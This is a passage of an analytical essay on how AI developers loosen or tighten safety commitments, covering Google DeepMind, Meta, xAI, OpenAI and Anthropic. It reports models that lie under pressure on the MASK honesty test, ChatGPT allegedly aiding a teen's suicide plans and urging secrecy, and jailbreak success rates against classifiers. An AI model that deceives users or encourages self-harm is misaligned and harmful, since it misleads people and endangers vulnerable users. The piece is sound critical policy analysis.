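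Other developers' actions count for more in the later versions. Version 1.0 had no provision for lowering safeguards because of what rivals did. In version 2.0, the company said it might adjust its recommended security for a model that was no more capable than others already widely available, provided those models had not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. Version 3.0 dropped that condition, and weaker security on comparable public models is now enough for an adjustment.

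Version 3.0 also extended the comparison to protections against misuse. If another company's public model has reached the same threshold and has less effective protections, Google DeepMind can count that in favour of releasing its own. Unlike OpenAI under its competitor clause, Google DeepMind does not have to disclose this or stay more protective than the rival. It can also treat its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models.

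Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also lets the company relax the alert itself. Version 3.0 gave only one reason for adjusting an alert threshold, that models were improving too fast for the safety margin, which is a reason to make the alert more sensitive. Version 3.1 adds that if a model sets off an alert, but the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the danger, its response may include "updating the alert threshold", presumably to a less sensitive setting. In the same situation, version 3.0 suggested more testing. An alert that goes off too early does need recalibrating, but the company would be doing it just after the alert had gone off, perhaps with a model waiting for release.

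Several other changes in version 3.1 are stricter. The company added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant" but not "severe", and these require proportionate safeguards. It also raised its recommended security for models with dangerous abilities in weapons, hacking or manipulation. The new standard covers threats from insiders, many of whom Anthropic had excluded from its own standard in May 2025.

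*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, calls the new version a meaningful improvement. The reviewer's main complaint is that the new governance section does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Version 2.0 at least named three councils that might approve a response plan.

None of the four versions makes the framework harder to loosen than to tighten. Since version 3.0, unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review each new text, but the company has not said they must approve it. In version 3.0, the company promised to update the framework at least once a year, but in version 3.1 it promises only a review. GovAI's reviewer notes that version 3.1 was the first to appear without a press release, but the company marked its earlier announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* by Flynn,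 King and Dragan (2025), as updated on the same day.

### The Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026, when version 3.0 was in force, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons longer before answering. According to Gallagher, the new Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract symbolic puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google had used for its risk evaluations, had scored 31.1%.

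The framework required a further risk assessment after a "material increase in performance". It did not define "material", but a 2.7-fold increase in the score seems to qualify. The comparison overstates what the update achieved, because 31.1% was the ordinary model's score, without Deep Think's extra reasoning.

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When The Midas Project asked again, Google said that it had also run "additional safety evaluations" and that these showed the update was safe.

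A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (a report on a model's abilities and tests). Techeconomy (2026) quotes Google's announcement, which called the new model the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think update. *Gemini update adds a new reasoning tier* gives Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 as 77.1%, much closer to the updated Deep Think's score than to Gemini 3 Pro's. This also suggests that the update used the new model, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the new model's highest setting works like a lighter version of Deep Think. Gallagher concludes that for seven days people appear to have been using an unannounced frontier model while Google pointed to the evaluation of the previous model.

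Outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke its commitment. Version 3.0 required Google to assess the risk but not to publish the assessment, so the "additional safety evaluations" may have been enough. Neither reply specified what those evaluations covered. The framework also allowed Google to skip steps where an earlier assessment was "still appropriate", which partly supports the first reply. But that reply holds only if Deep Think ran on the model that Google had tested. If it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and if that counts as a new model, Google had to assess that model before its first release, regardless of how much its scores had improved.

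Two months later, version 3.1 changed the rule so that a material gain in performance requires a full assessment only if Google DeepMind also believes the gain could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks. In a case like Deep Think, the company could now skip the full assessment by arguing that being better at abstract puzzles does not help anyone build a weapon.

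The change has a sensible rationale, since companies update their models constantly and many improvements don't affect severe risks. Google DeepMind may also run lighter versions of its early warning tests to check. However, a new assessment is meant to find out whether the risk has changed, and the company now has to judge that before deciding whether to do one. The framework's list of changes doesn't include this one, only "more detail on our risk management process". GovAI's reviewer counted the rewritten process as an improvement, partly because it makes it clearer when and how the company reassesses new versions.

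### Meta's promise to stop development

Meta's original Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, made a more direct commitment. If a model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophic attacks Meta had identified, and Meta could not reduce the risk, the company would stop developing it.

Meta replaced that framework in April 2026. In the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, the thresholds depend on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to such an attack. This is stricter, because a model can contribute substantially to something that was already possible without it. The old wording also made Meta's duty depend on other developers, because once a rival had released a model that could enable an attack, no Meta model could uniquely enable that attack.

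Meta has, however, weakened its commitment on what it will do at the threshold. The 2025 framework committed it to stop development and apply a list of measures. The corresponding sentence in the new framework commits it only to "implement the measures outlined in Table 1", which allows a stop but no longer requires one.

The reviewers for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) appear to have had this pledge in mind. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found Meta among the companies that had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause development near a danger threshold, and called such changes "moving the goalposts". Axios notes that the panel includes several people who have long campaigned on the dangers of advanced AI. The same index moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth overall, so the reviewers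 were not criticizing all of its safety work.

Meta does not appear to have answered the criticism. Three months before the index came out, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) had called the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". That is fair of the threshold but not of the sentence about stopping. Because Meta made both changes in one revision, it could accurately describe the whole as stricter while softening the commitment that would have been most burdensome to keep.

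### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's first framework, published in February 2025, was a draft. In it, xAI (2025) said that it expected the framework to apply only to models it had not yet begun to develop, and that it planned to publish an update within three months. The update took six. When xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) appeared on 20 August, it contained something unusual, a number that a model had to meet before release. The company's condition for deploying a system was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

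MASK tests a model's honesty by asking it a question neutrally, to learn its normal answer, and then asking again in a situation that pressures it to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model answers consistently when asked neutrally but contradicts that answer under pressure. xAI used the test because it thought a tendency to deceive could make people more likely to lose control of a model. xAI's limit was lenient, since a model that lied on 49 questions out of 100 would pass.

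About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives the model's dishonesty rate as 71.9%, almost 22 points over the limit and higher than the rate for Grok 4, the company's main model. xAI thought its safety training might be partly responsible, because the training had taught the model to answer every request that did not show clear intent to do something prohibited.

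The company released the model anyway. It said it had built the model for coding agents and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the results did "not currently pose serious concerns". The model card does not mention the limit.

The sentence that sets the limit makes no exception for coding models. xAI's reason is also hard to reconcile with another part of the same card, where it wrote that people could use the model for general chat and that it had therefore run most of its usual tests. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with an agent than with a chatbot. xAI ran MASK without the software that lets the model work as an agent, so the result provided no evidence about honesty in the setting where it expected people to use the model. This gap weakens a possible reply from xAI, that MASK measures lies in conversation and reveals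 little about how a model behaves while writing software.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique first posted on LessWrong, also raises a reasonable objection to the limit itself, arguing that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If so, exceeding the limit may have done little harm, and meeting it would have provided little reassurance. A week after first publishing the critique, its author reported that xAI had not replied.

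Because the limit was a precise number, anyone could see the departure by comparing 71.9% with 50%, without inside information or an interpretation of the word "material". But no one outside the company could enforce the limit. xAI ran the test, decided that the result did not matter for this model and released it, without having to amend the framework or persuade anyone else. xAI had said only that it "may publish" results of this kind, so outsiders could see the departure only because the company chose to publish the score.

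Later models scored close to the limit. Microsoft's AI model catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists a dishonesty rate of 47% for that model when it reasons before answering and 63% when it does not. xAI had not specified which setting counted, so the model was within the limit or well over it depending on how people used it.

Gallagher reports that Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. She calls this an "honesty rate" but evidently means a dishonesty rate, since she places it just below the threshold. A score this close is weak evidence that the model's true rate is below the threshold. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can easily move a score near 50% by three points in either direction, so a model with a true rate of 51% could well score 49%. A limit meant to err towards caution would have required a margin, such as a score below 47%.

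xAI kept the limit when it revised the framework at the end of the year. But in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) it also wrote that, for some kinds of release, the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that it might share with trusted parties if this helped defenders more than attackers. The wording is broader than the example, and would let xAI release a model that exceeded the limit while still following its framework.

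The current version appears to have no such limit. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, refers to "a set of benchmarks" for loss of control without naming one or giving a maximum score. xAI also appears to have dropped a requirement that models answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Instead, it will decide whether the risks are acceptable by an "overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

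Some of xAI's new text is stricter than the old. The company now promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year, and it applies the test of acceptable risk to development as well as release. An overall judgement can also account for dangers that a single honesty test would miss, but xAI makes that judgement itself, and outsiders have no figure to check it against.

xAI still measures honesty. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on a variant called "MASK-Rectified", and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) records that the company corrected that model's MASK result five days after first publishing the card. Under the August 2025 framework, a correction like that could have moved a released model from one side of the limit to the other. Under the present one, even a score of 71.9% would not exceed any published maximum.

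## ChatGPT's restrictions for distressed and young users

OpenAI's rules for how ChatGPT responds to people who mention suicide apply to conversations that take place every day, whereas the safety frameworks discussed so far address disasters that have not happened. OpenAI tightened its safeguards for such users after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company that August. Seven weeks after the lawsuit, chief executive Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would relax restrictions for most users. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI had already relaxed its rules twice before their son's death without saying so.

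### The rules on self-harm, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI first published the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, in May 2024. Before that, it had a shorter set of guidelines from July 2022. The *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, the family's law firm, quotes these guidelines and argues that OpenAI weakened the rules in May 2024 and again in February 2025.

| Version | Rule on self-harm | How the model should treat the conversation |
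|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | Give a refusal such as "I can't answer that" |
| May 2024 | The model "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | Let users feel heard, offer crisis resources, and "not change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | Same ban, plus a duty to advise immediate help if the user is in imminent danger | Similar but more detailed, and "never change or quit the conversation" |

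The family reads the 2022 guidelines as a ban on any discussion of suicide. The quoted text is narrower. It covers requests for content that promotes or depicts self-harm, which someone who writes that they feel hopeless has not made. Still, the only response the guidelines allowed was a refusal, and OpenAI replaced it in 2024 with an instruction to keep talking.

It is unclear whether this made users less safe. A bare "I can't answer that" doesn't tell a person in crisis where to find help, whereas OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) called for crisis resources suited to the user's location. But a model that never ends a conversation has many more chances to say something harmful. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended a middle course in an open letter, which the family's lawyers cite. They wanted ChatGPT to respond to any suicidal thought by immediately saying that it was not human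 and could not give the support needed, and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line.

The family claims that in February 2025 OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of "disallowed content". The 2024 text has no list of that name, but it puts the self-harm ban under "Don't provide information hazards", next to the ban on instructions for weapons of mass destruction. The February 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), puts information hazards under "Do not generate disallowed content" and self-harm under "Take extra care in risky situations". So OpenAI did move the self-harm ban to a section with a milder heading.

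The ban on encouraging self-harm kept its wording and its "platform" authority, which neither users nor the developers who build on OpenAI's models can override. The same section also requires the model to refuse help with crimes, so its heading does not mean that caution is always enough. The February text includes an example in which the model refuses to discuss methods of suicide. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the new version, listed "Do not encourage self-harm" among the rules, and the family's lawyers acknowledge that the ban remained.

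The lawyers also argue that OpenAI gave the model contradictory orders by telling it to stay in the conversation whatever happened and also to avoid enabling self-harm. Under the Spec's order of authority, the ban on enabling self-harm outranks the instruction to stay, which was only a default in 2024 and had "user" authority, below "platform", in 2025. The two might still have clashed in practice, because a model does not look up its rules. OpenAI planned to use the Spec as guidance for the people who produce training data, but wrote in May 2024 that it had not yet used the document in that form. *SpecEval* (2025) set out to measure whether models follow such documents at all.

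### The lawsuit and OpenAI's answer

The complaint quotes conversations in which ChatGPT gave Raine practical help with his plans, discouraged him from letting his family find out, and offered to draft a farewell note. If the quotations are accurate, these replies broke the ban in both versions of the Model Spec, so the family still needs to show how the revisions led to the replies.

Their lawyers point to the timing of the February revision. Raine's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and his messages about self-harm increased tenfold. But a worsening crisis could also explain the increase, and according to the lawyers' chronology, ChatGPT was already discussing methods with him in January, before the revision. The timing fits the May 2024 change better, since Raine began using ChatGPT regularly that September.

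The length of the conversations is a more convincing link. According to the complaint, GPT-4o, the model Raine used, had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single prompts, but scored 73.5% on tests with several rounds of conversation. The longer tests may also have contained harder questions, so length may not explain the whole difference. But OpenAI acknowledged, in a post the complaint quotes, that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". An instruction never to quit keeps a distressed user in a long conversation, where the ban is more likely to fail.

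OpenAI published that post, *Helping people when they need it most*, on the day the family sued. It wrote that it trains ChatGPT to refuse to help people hurt themselves and to direct them to crisis lines. It also said that classifiers automatically block replies that violate this training, with stronger protections for minors. In court, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would exempt it from the stricter standards of product liability law.

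The family amended its complaint on 22 October 2025 to add the allegations about the February revision, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that relaxing the safeguards was an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". In its announcement of the revision, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI had instead given customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom as its reasons, and said that guardrails remained in place.

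No court appears to have decided which account is right. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge joined the case with similar ones. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases in all. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 and reported that they would wait until a trial judge was assigned. By August that judge, Ethan Schulman, was approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product.

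### The tightening after August 2025

The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the family's original lawsuit asked for mandatory age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI adopted some of these measures.

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, change its settings and block access at set hours. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death* reports that OpenAI also promised to contact parents by email, text message and phone alert if it saw "signs of acute distress", unless they had opted out. The family's lawyers called the controls superficial because they do nothing until a parent finds them and switches them on. They also claimed that the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses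 suicide. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's promise, unless the lawyers meant that a child can discuss suicide without showing what OpenAI counts as acute distress.

OpenAI also began routing some sensitive conversations to other models it considered better suited to them. Software makes the switch automatically, so no one has to approve the tighter safeguard. It depends on recognising distress, which may not be clear from a single message. OpenAI says it trained ChatGPT to consider earlier parts of a conversation, so that it can refuse a request that would seem ordinary by itself but is alarming after signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI worked with mental health experts on this and also wanted to avoid "overreacting in ordinary conversations".

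OpenAI did not bring back the flat refusal. The overview of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) from 11 April, the day Raine died, mentions categories of request that require "refusal or extra caution". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) from 27 October uses the phrase "refusal or safe completion". A safe completion answers as far as is safe and leaves out the rest. The family's lawyers thought the missing refusal rule mattered more than everything OpenAI had added.

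### The announcement of October 2025

On 14 October 2025 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. He said the company had since "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, so it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". Within weeks, he wrote, users would be able to choose a ChatGPT that behaved more like GPT-4o, for example by acting like a friend. In December, once OpenAI had introduced age checks more fully, it would allow "erotica for verified adults".

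The reason is legitimate, because safeguards that treat every user as fragile burden many people who are not. That burden is c in the earlier calculation. But Altman gives no evidence about p or H in his post. He reports no test results, and he does not identify the new tools or say what would count as having mitigated the problem. His release condition is weaker than the one Anthropic set for Claude Opus 4, which at least referred to a written threshold.

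Such evidence matters because the number of people involved is large. The complaint quotes an interview from the previous month in which Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died by suicide. His figure is a guess at how many people who die by suicide had used ChatGPT, and it does not mean that ChatGPT caused their deaths. But if a change in ChatGPT's behaviour altered the outcome for even 1% of them, for better or worse, it would affect about 780 people a year.

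The Raine family objected in its amended complaint eight days later. Its lawyers denied that OpenAI had ever made ChatGPT restrictive or mitigated anything, and noted that minors could still use GPT-4o. They saw the plan for erotica as another attempt to draw users into an emotional relationship with the product. The lawyers' denial goes too far, because OpenAI did add restrictions in September. Their complaint about GPT-4o is stronger, because Altman was promising that ChatGPT would behave like that model again while the company was defending a lawsuit over the model's effects.

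OpenAI was considering adult content before the lawsuit. In the February 2025 Model Spec, it wrote that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring how to allow erotica in age-appropriate settings. The December launch did not happen. After repeated postponements, the project had no release date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), published in September. OpenAI had announced a date before it was ready to relax this restriction, but it kept the restriction in place when that date came.

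### Age prediction as an asymmetric rule

To treat adults like adults, as OpenAI plans to, it must know which users are adults. Its age prediction system estimates this from how people use their accounts. When the system is in doubt, it automatically applies the under-18 settings, and an adult must verify their age to leave them. This makes the restrictions easier to apply than to lift. A reactor protection system follows the same principle if it is designed to shut down the reactor when the protection system itself fails.

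The system became more important on 18 August 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that every user under 18 whom OpenAI could detect would get the new version. Bonifacic (2026) likewise wrote in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that OpenAI would try to enrol them automatically. The new version has tighter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual content, according to Elgan (2026) in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*. It also must not use romantic language or suggest that it has feelings for the user.

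Suppose putting an adult in the teen version does harm c, and leaving a minor in the adult version does harm H. If p is the chance that a user is a minor, the expected harm is (1 − p) × c from restricting the user and p × H from not restricting them. Restricting is better whenever p is greater than c/(c + H). If the harm to a minor is 19 times the harm to an adult, the system should restrict anyone with more than a 5% chance of being under 18.

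OpenAI does not appear to have published the system's error rates, so the following figures are invented. Imagine 100 million adult users and 10 million minors.

| | Looser cutoff | Stricter cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Share of minors the system misses | 10% | 5% |
| Minors left in the adult version | 1 million | 500,000 |
| Share of adults it wrongly restricts | 5% | 15% |
| Adults put in the teen version | 5 million | 15 million |

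Even with the looser cutoff, 5 million of the 14 million people in the teen version are adults. Moving to the stricter cutoff protects another 500,000 minors but restricts another 10 million adults, or 20 adults for each minor. The move is worthwhile only if H is more than 20 times c.

Verification changes this calculation because it lets adults who are wrongly classed as minors correct the mistake. If it takes a minute, c is small and OpenAI can use a strict cutoff. But some adults have no suitable documents, and others do not want to connect their identity to an account in which they discuss their health, sexuality or state of mind. For them, c is the burden of either the restrictions or the loss of privacy. Age prediction also reduces everyone's privacy, because the system has to analyse adults' behaviour to find the minors among them. Teenagers lose some further privacy when OpenAI alerts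 their parents, though Elgan notes that the alerts contain limited information and that parents cannot read the conversations.

A more serious failure occurs when a minor passes verification with someone else's document. The system then has proof of age that outweighs its own estimate that the user is underage, so the safeguard may never come back on.

Correct classification also helps only if the teen version works. If the system caught 90% of minors and the teen version's guardrails worked 80% of the time, a minor would be protected as intended only 72% of the time. On 7 October, Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, had found that the guardrails did not work as promised. A week later, eight US states sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. Bernard and Hendrix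 (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the states' accusations resemble those that Meta had recently settled over teenagers' use of social media.

OpenAI also said it had restricted ChatGPT because of mental health, but adults can lift the restrictions by proving their age. A suicidal 19-year-old can pass the check as easily as any other adult, and then has only the safeguards that apply to all adults. Elgan objects to having separate teen and adult versions for a similar reason, arguing that the teen version shows OpenAI could switch off harmful features for everyone but chooses not to. The reply is that adults have a claim to make their own choices, which is why OpenAI's detection of distress has to work for users of every age.

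The barrier to relaxing these safeguards applies to users but not to OpenAI. An adult cannot leave the teen settings without proof of age, but OpenAI can loosen those settings, or raise the level of suspicion needed to apply them, without any user verifying their age.

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can examine the alleged quiet relaxation because OpenAI published the texts. Its public repository for the *Model Spec* contains every version since February 2025, and the May 2024 version is also available. The self-harm ban moved to another section with its wording unchanged, and the instruction that the model "should not" quit the conversation became "should never". Outsiders cannot see why OpenAI made these edits or whether they changed how it trained its models. The family's lawyers make their claims about OpenAI's internal data only "on information and belief", meaning that they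 do not have the documents. The lawsuit may eventually force OpenAI to produce them.

Altman openly stated the direction of the change and the reason for it, but he gave outsiders less to compare. He did not provide old and new wording or list the restrictions that OpenAI would lift. Critics could object before the change took effect, which the Raines had no chance to do in 2024. They could also see that the adult content had not arrived. But to check whether OpenAI had mitigated the mental health problems, they would have needed results from long conversations with distressed users, before and after the safeguards changed. Outside testers can imitate such conversations, as Common Sense Media did with the teen version, but only OpenAI has the real conversations.

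## Request filters, verified access and permissions for AI agents

OpenAI's age prediction sorts whole accounts, but many other automatic safeguards act on single requests or on single commands that an AI agent is about to run. They tighten within seconds, without anyone's approval. Whether they are harder to relax than to tighten depends on who can grant an exception and, for agents, on whether the agent can grant one to itself.

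### Biology filters and their exemptions

Anthropic exempts some customers with a legitimate need from the biology classifiers it introduced with Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), its staff vet each customer by hand, checking that the organisation is legitimate, complies with the company's policies and keeps its information secure. Security matters because anyone who steals an exempt customer's API key, the password a program uses to reach the model, can use the exemption too. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch black markets for such keys.

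OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use of the model. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, which have both beneficial and harmful applications. The models still block anything connected with making weapons, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

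These exemptions relax a filter for a few vetted customers, but in August 2026 Anthropic relaxed one for everybody. It had launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, because its tests showed the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. Blocked requests went to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, so users still got an answer. Anthropic knew the filter would catch many harmless questions, but the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter.

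Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company then rewrote the classifier's rules, asked inside and outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. It still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, along with a margin of questions that are very probably harmless, so professional biologists still cannot use Fable for most of their work. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that the company is setting up an access programme for them with the US government and has enrolled the first participants.

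Anthropic announced and explained this relaxation, but the 85% figure measures only how much less the filter obstructs users. Anthropic wrote that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gave no rate. Because Fable's filter started out very broad, Anthropic could also narrow it a long way without breaking its promise to keep protections at least as robust as those of May 2025, which blocked a much narrower range of biology.

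### Regaining access to cybersecurity tools

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it used classifiers to look for suspicious hacking activity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, high-risk requests went to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in cybersecurity. Users could get the stronger model back by verifying their identity, and a company could request access for its whole team. An identity check mainly discourages misuse, because OpenAI then knows who is responsible, but it doesn't show that the suspicious request was harmless.

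OpenAI also planned to judge most requests individually instead of restricting whole accounts. This would largely remove the need to set conditions for lifting restrictions, because blocking one request doesn't affect the next, while a restricted account stays restricted until someone restores it.

The access programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of cybersecurity products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue, for individuals and organisations, makes some models refuse fewer defensive tasks, such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations that do more advanced work, such as authorised tests of a system's defences.

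OpenAI reviews every application, but approval alone does not lift the safeguards. Someone in charge at the customer must enable access for particular users or projects, and in the Codex app each user must then switch it on. If anyone skips a step, the standard safeguards still apply. Exemptions also do not automatically extend to new models. GPT-6 Sol refuses less under Daybreak Blue, but the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Daybreak Red.

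Access is much easier to lose than to regain. Individuals can lose it by turning off the extra account security that OpenAI requires, or by no longer having an approved physical security key. Correcting the problem doesn't restore access. They must verify their identity again and reapply, and OpenAI may reject them. Its support staff cannot override a verification decision. When OpenAI found a fault in its own verification process, it also removed access from the affected accounts, apologised, and told their owners to reapply under the current requirements.

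OpenAI uses a gentler rule for programs that reach its models through the API, the interface for software developers. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a customer's traffic passes a threshold of suspicious activity, the company may cut off access to its High and Critical cyber models while it reviews the activity. The restriction appears to last seven days, and customers can appeal to have it lifted sooner. If a customer's software labels each of its users, OpenAI can suspend a single user after a human review and warnings. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation.

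| Exemption | Who grants it | How long it lasts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, after manual vetting | No stated term | Anthropic can restore the blocking after misuse |
| OpenAI, life sciences | OpenAI, for select institutions | No stated term | No stated procedure, though OpenAI monitors for abuse |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, individuals | OpenAI, after an identity check and review | While the account meets the security and plan requirements | Lapses if it stops meeting them, and the user must reapply |
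| OpenAI, cybersecurity, organisations | OpenAI, after review, and then the customer's own administrators | No stated term | Administrators can switch it off, and OpenAI can suspend access to its cyber models |

Neither company appears to set an expiry date for these exemptions, although Anthropic's permissions for its own staff to access model weights expire automatically. A customer's exemption continues until someone notices a reason to end it, even if the project that justified it finished long ago. OpenAI can continuously check that individuals meet its security requirements, which partly makes up for this. But those requirements only protect the account from theft and don't show whether its owner still needs the exemption.

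### What a filter costs

Filters use computing power, and they annoy customers when they block harmless requests. Anthropic measured both drawbacks for its first Constitutional Classifiers, the system behind its biology filter. *Constitutional Classifiers*, which Anthropic published in February 2025, reported that a prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attack, but with high refusal rates and computing costs. An updated version increased refusals by only 0.38% but still added 23.7% to computing costs, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that these drawbacks had limited the system's viability.

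The replacement works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a very simple detector that reads the model's internal activity while the model writes an answer. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe needs almost no extra computing. If the probe's score is high, a separate AI model examines the exchange. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to this second stage. A false alarm from the probe uses a little more computing but doesn't itself cause a refusal, so Anthropic can set a low threshold for flagging exchanges.

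The researchers compared four designs. They paid people to attack each one, and counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, which checks questions and answers separately | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
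| One classifier that reads each answer together with its question | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence, the cheaper one first | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final design, with the probe first | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. The new architecture explains little of that fall, because their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%. The saving in computing is much more impressive. If the earlier design adds 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model, the final one adds about 0.8%.

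The evidence that the final design is also more robust is weaker, because it rests on a single high-risk jailbreak found in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier design's rate, the attackers would have found 3.7 on average. If attempts succeed or fail independently, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time at that rate.

A cheaper filter is easier to keep because it is worth having at a lower level of danger. The threshold from the earlier calculation, c/H, falls in proportion to the cost. Suppose computing is the whole cost and the threshold is one in a thousand. Cutting the cost to 3.5% of its original level lowers the threshold to about one in 29,000. The company would then need a far more reassuring test result to justify removing the filter, and would save much less by doing so.

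Customers put less pressure on Anthropic to weaken a filter that wrongly refuses fewer requests. A service that receives 10 million harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse 38,000 of them at a rate of 0.38%, but 5,000 at 0.05%. Anthropic could still remove the more accurate filter by the same procedure as before, but it has less reason to.

### Caution in the models' own instructions

Besides adding classifiers, developers can build an asymmetry into the instructions they train the model to follow. In its constitution for Claude, a document published in January 2026 that describes how the model should think and behave, Anthropic asks Claude to examine requests to unlock behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful. This applies to requests from both users and operators, the businesses that build products on Claude.

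In one of the constitution's examples, a user's message contains text that claims to come from the operator. Claude usually can't check such a claim, so it should be wary if the text would lift a restriction. But if the operator has allowed swearing and the text asks Claude not to swear, Claude can comply, since it would do that for any user. People therefore need to establish their authority only when they want less restraint. Anthropic does not intend this as a general preference for refusing, and also warns there that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

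OpenAI's Model Spec appears to have no equivalent general rule. In an ordinary conflict under its order of authority, a developer's instruction outranks a user's whether it loosens or tightens the model's behaviour. The platform-level rules create some asymmetry because neither developers nor users can override them. OpenAI also favours restraint when it is unsure of a user's age.

Anthropic's rule is only as reliable as the training behind it, and it works only if the model can tell which requests loosen a safeguard. This is easy for requests about swearing but harder during a long task on a computer, where an instruction to do less of one thing can weaken protection against something else.

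### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

An agent such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can edit files, run commands and delete data on its user's computer. The usual safeguard is a permission prompt, where the agent stops before acting and waits for the user to approve or reject the action. In principle this is strict, because the action stays blocked unless the user deliberately approves it.

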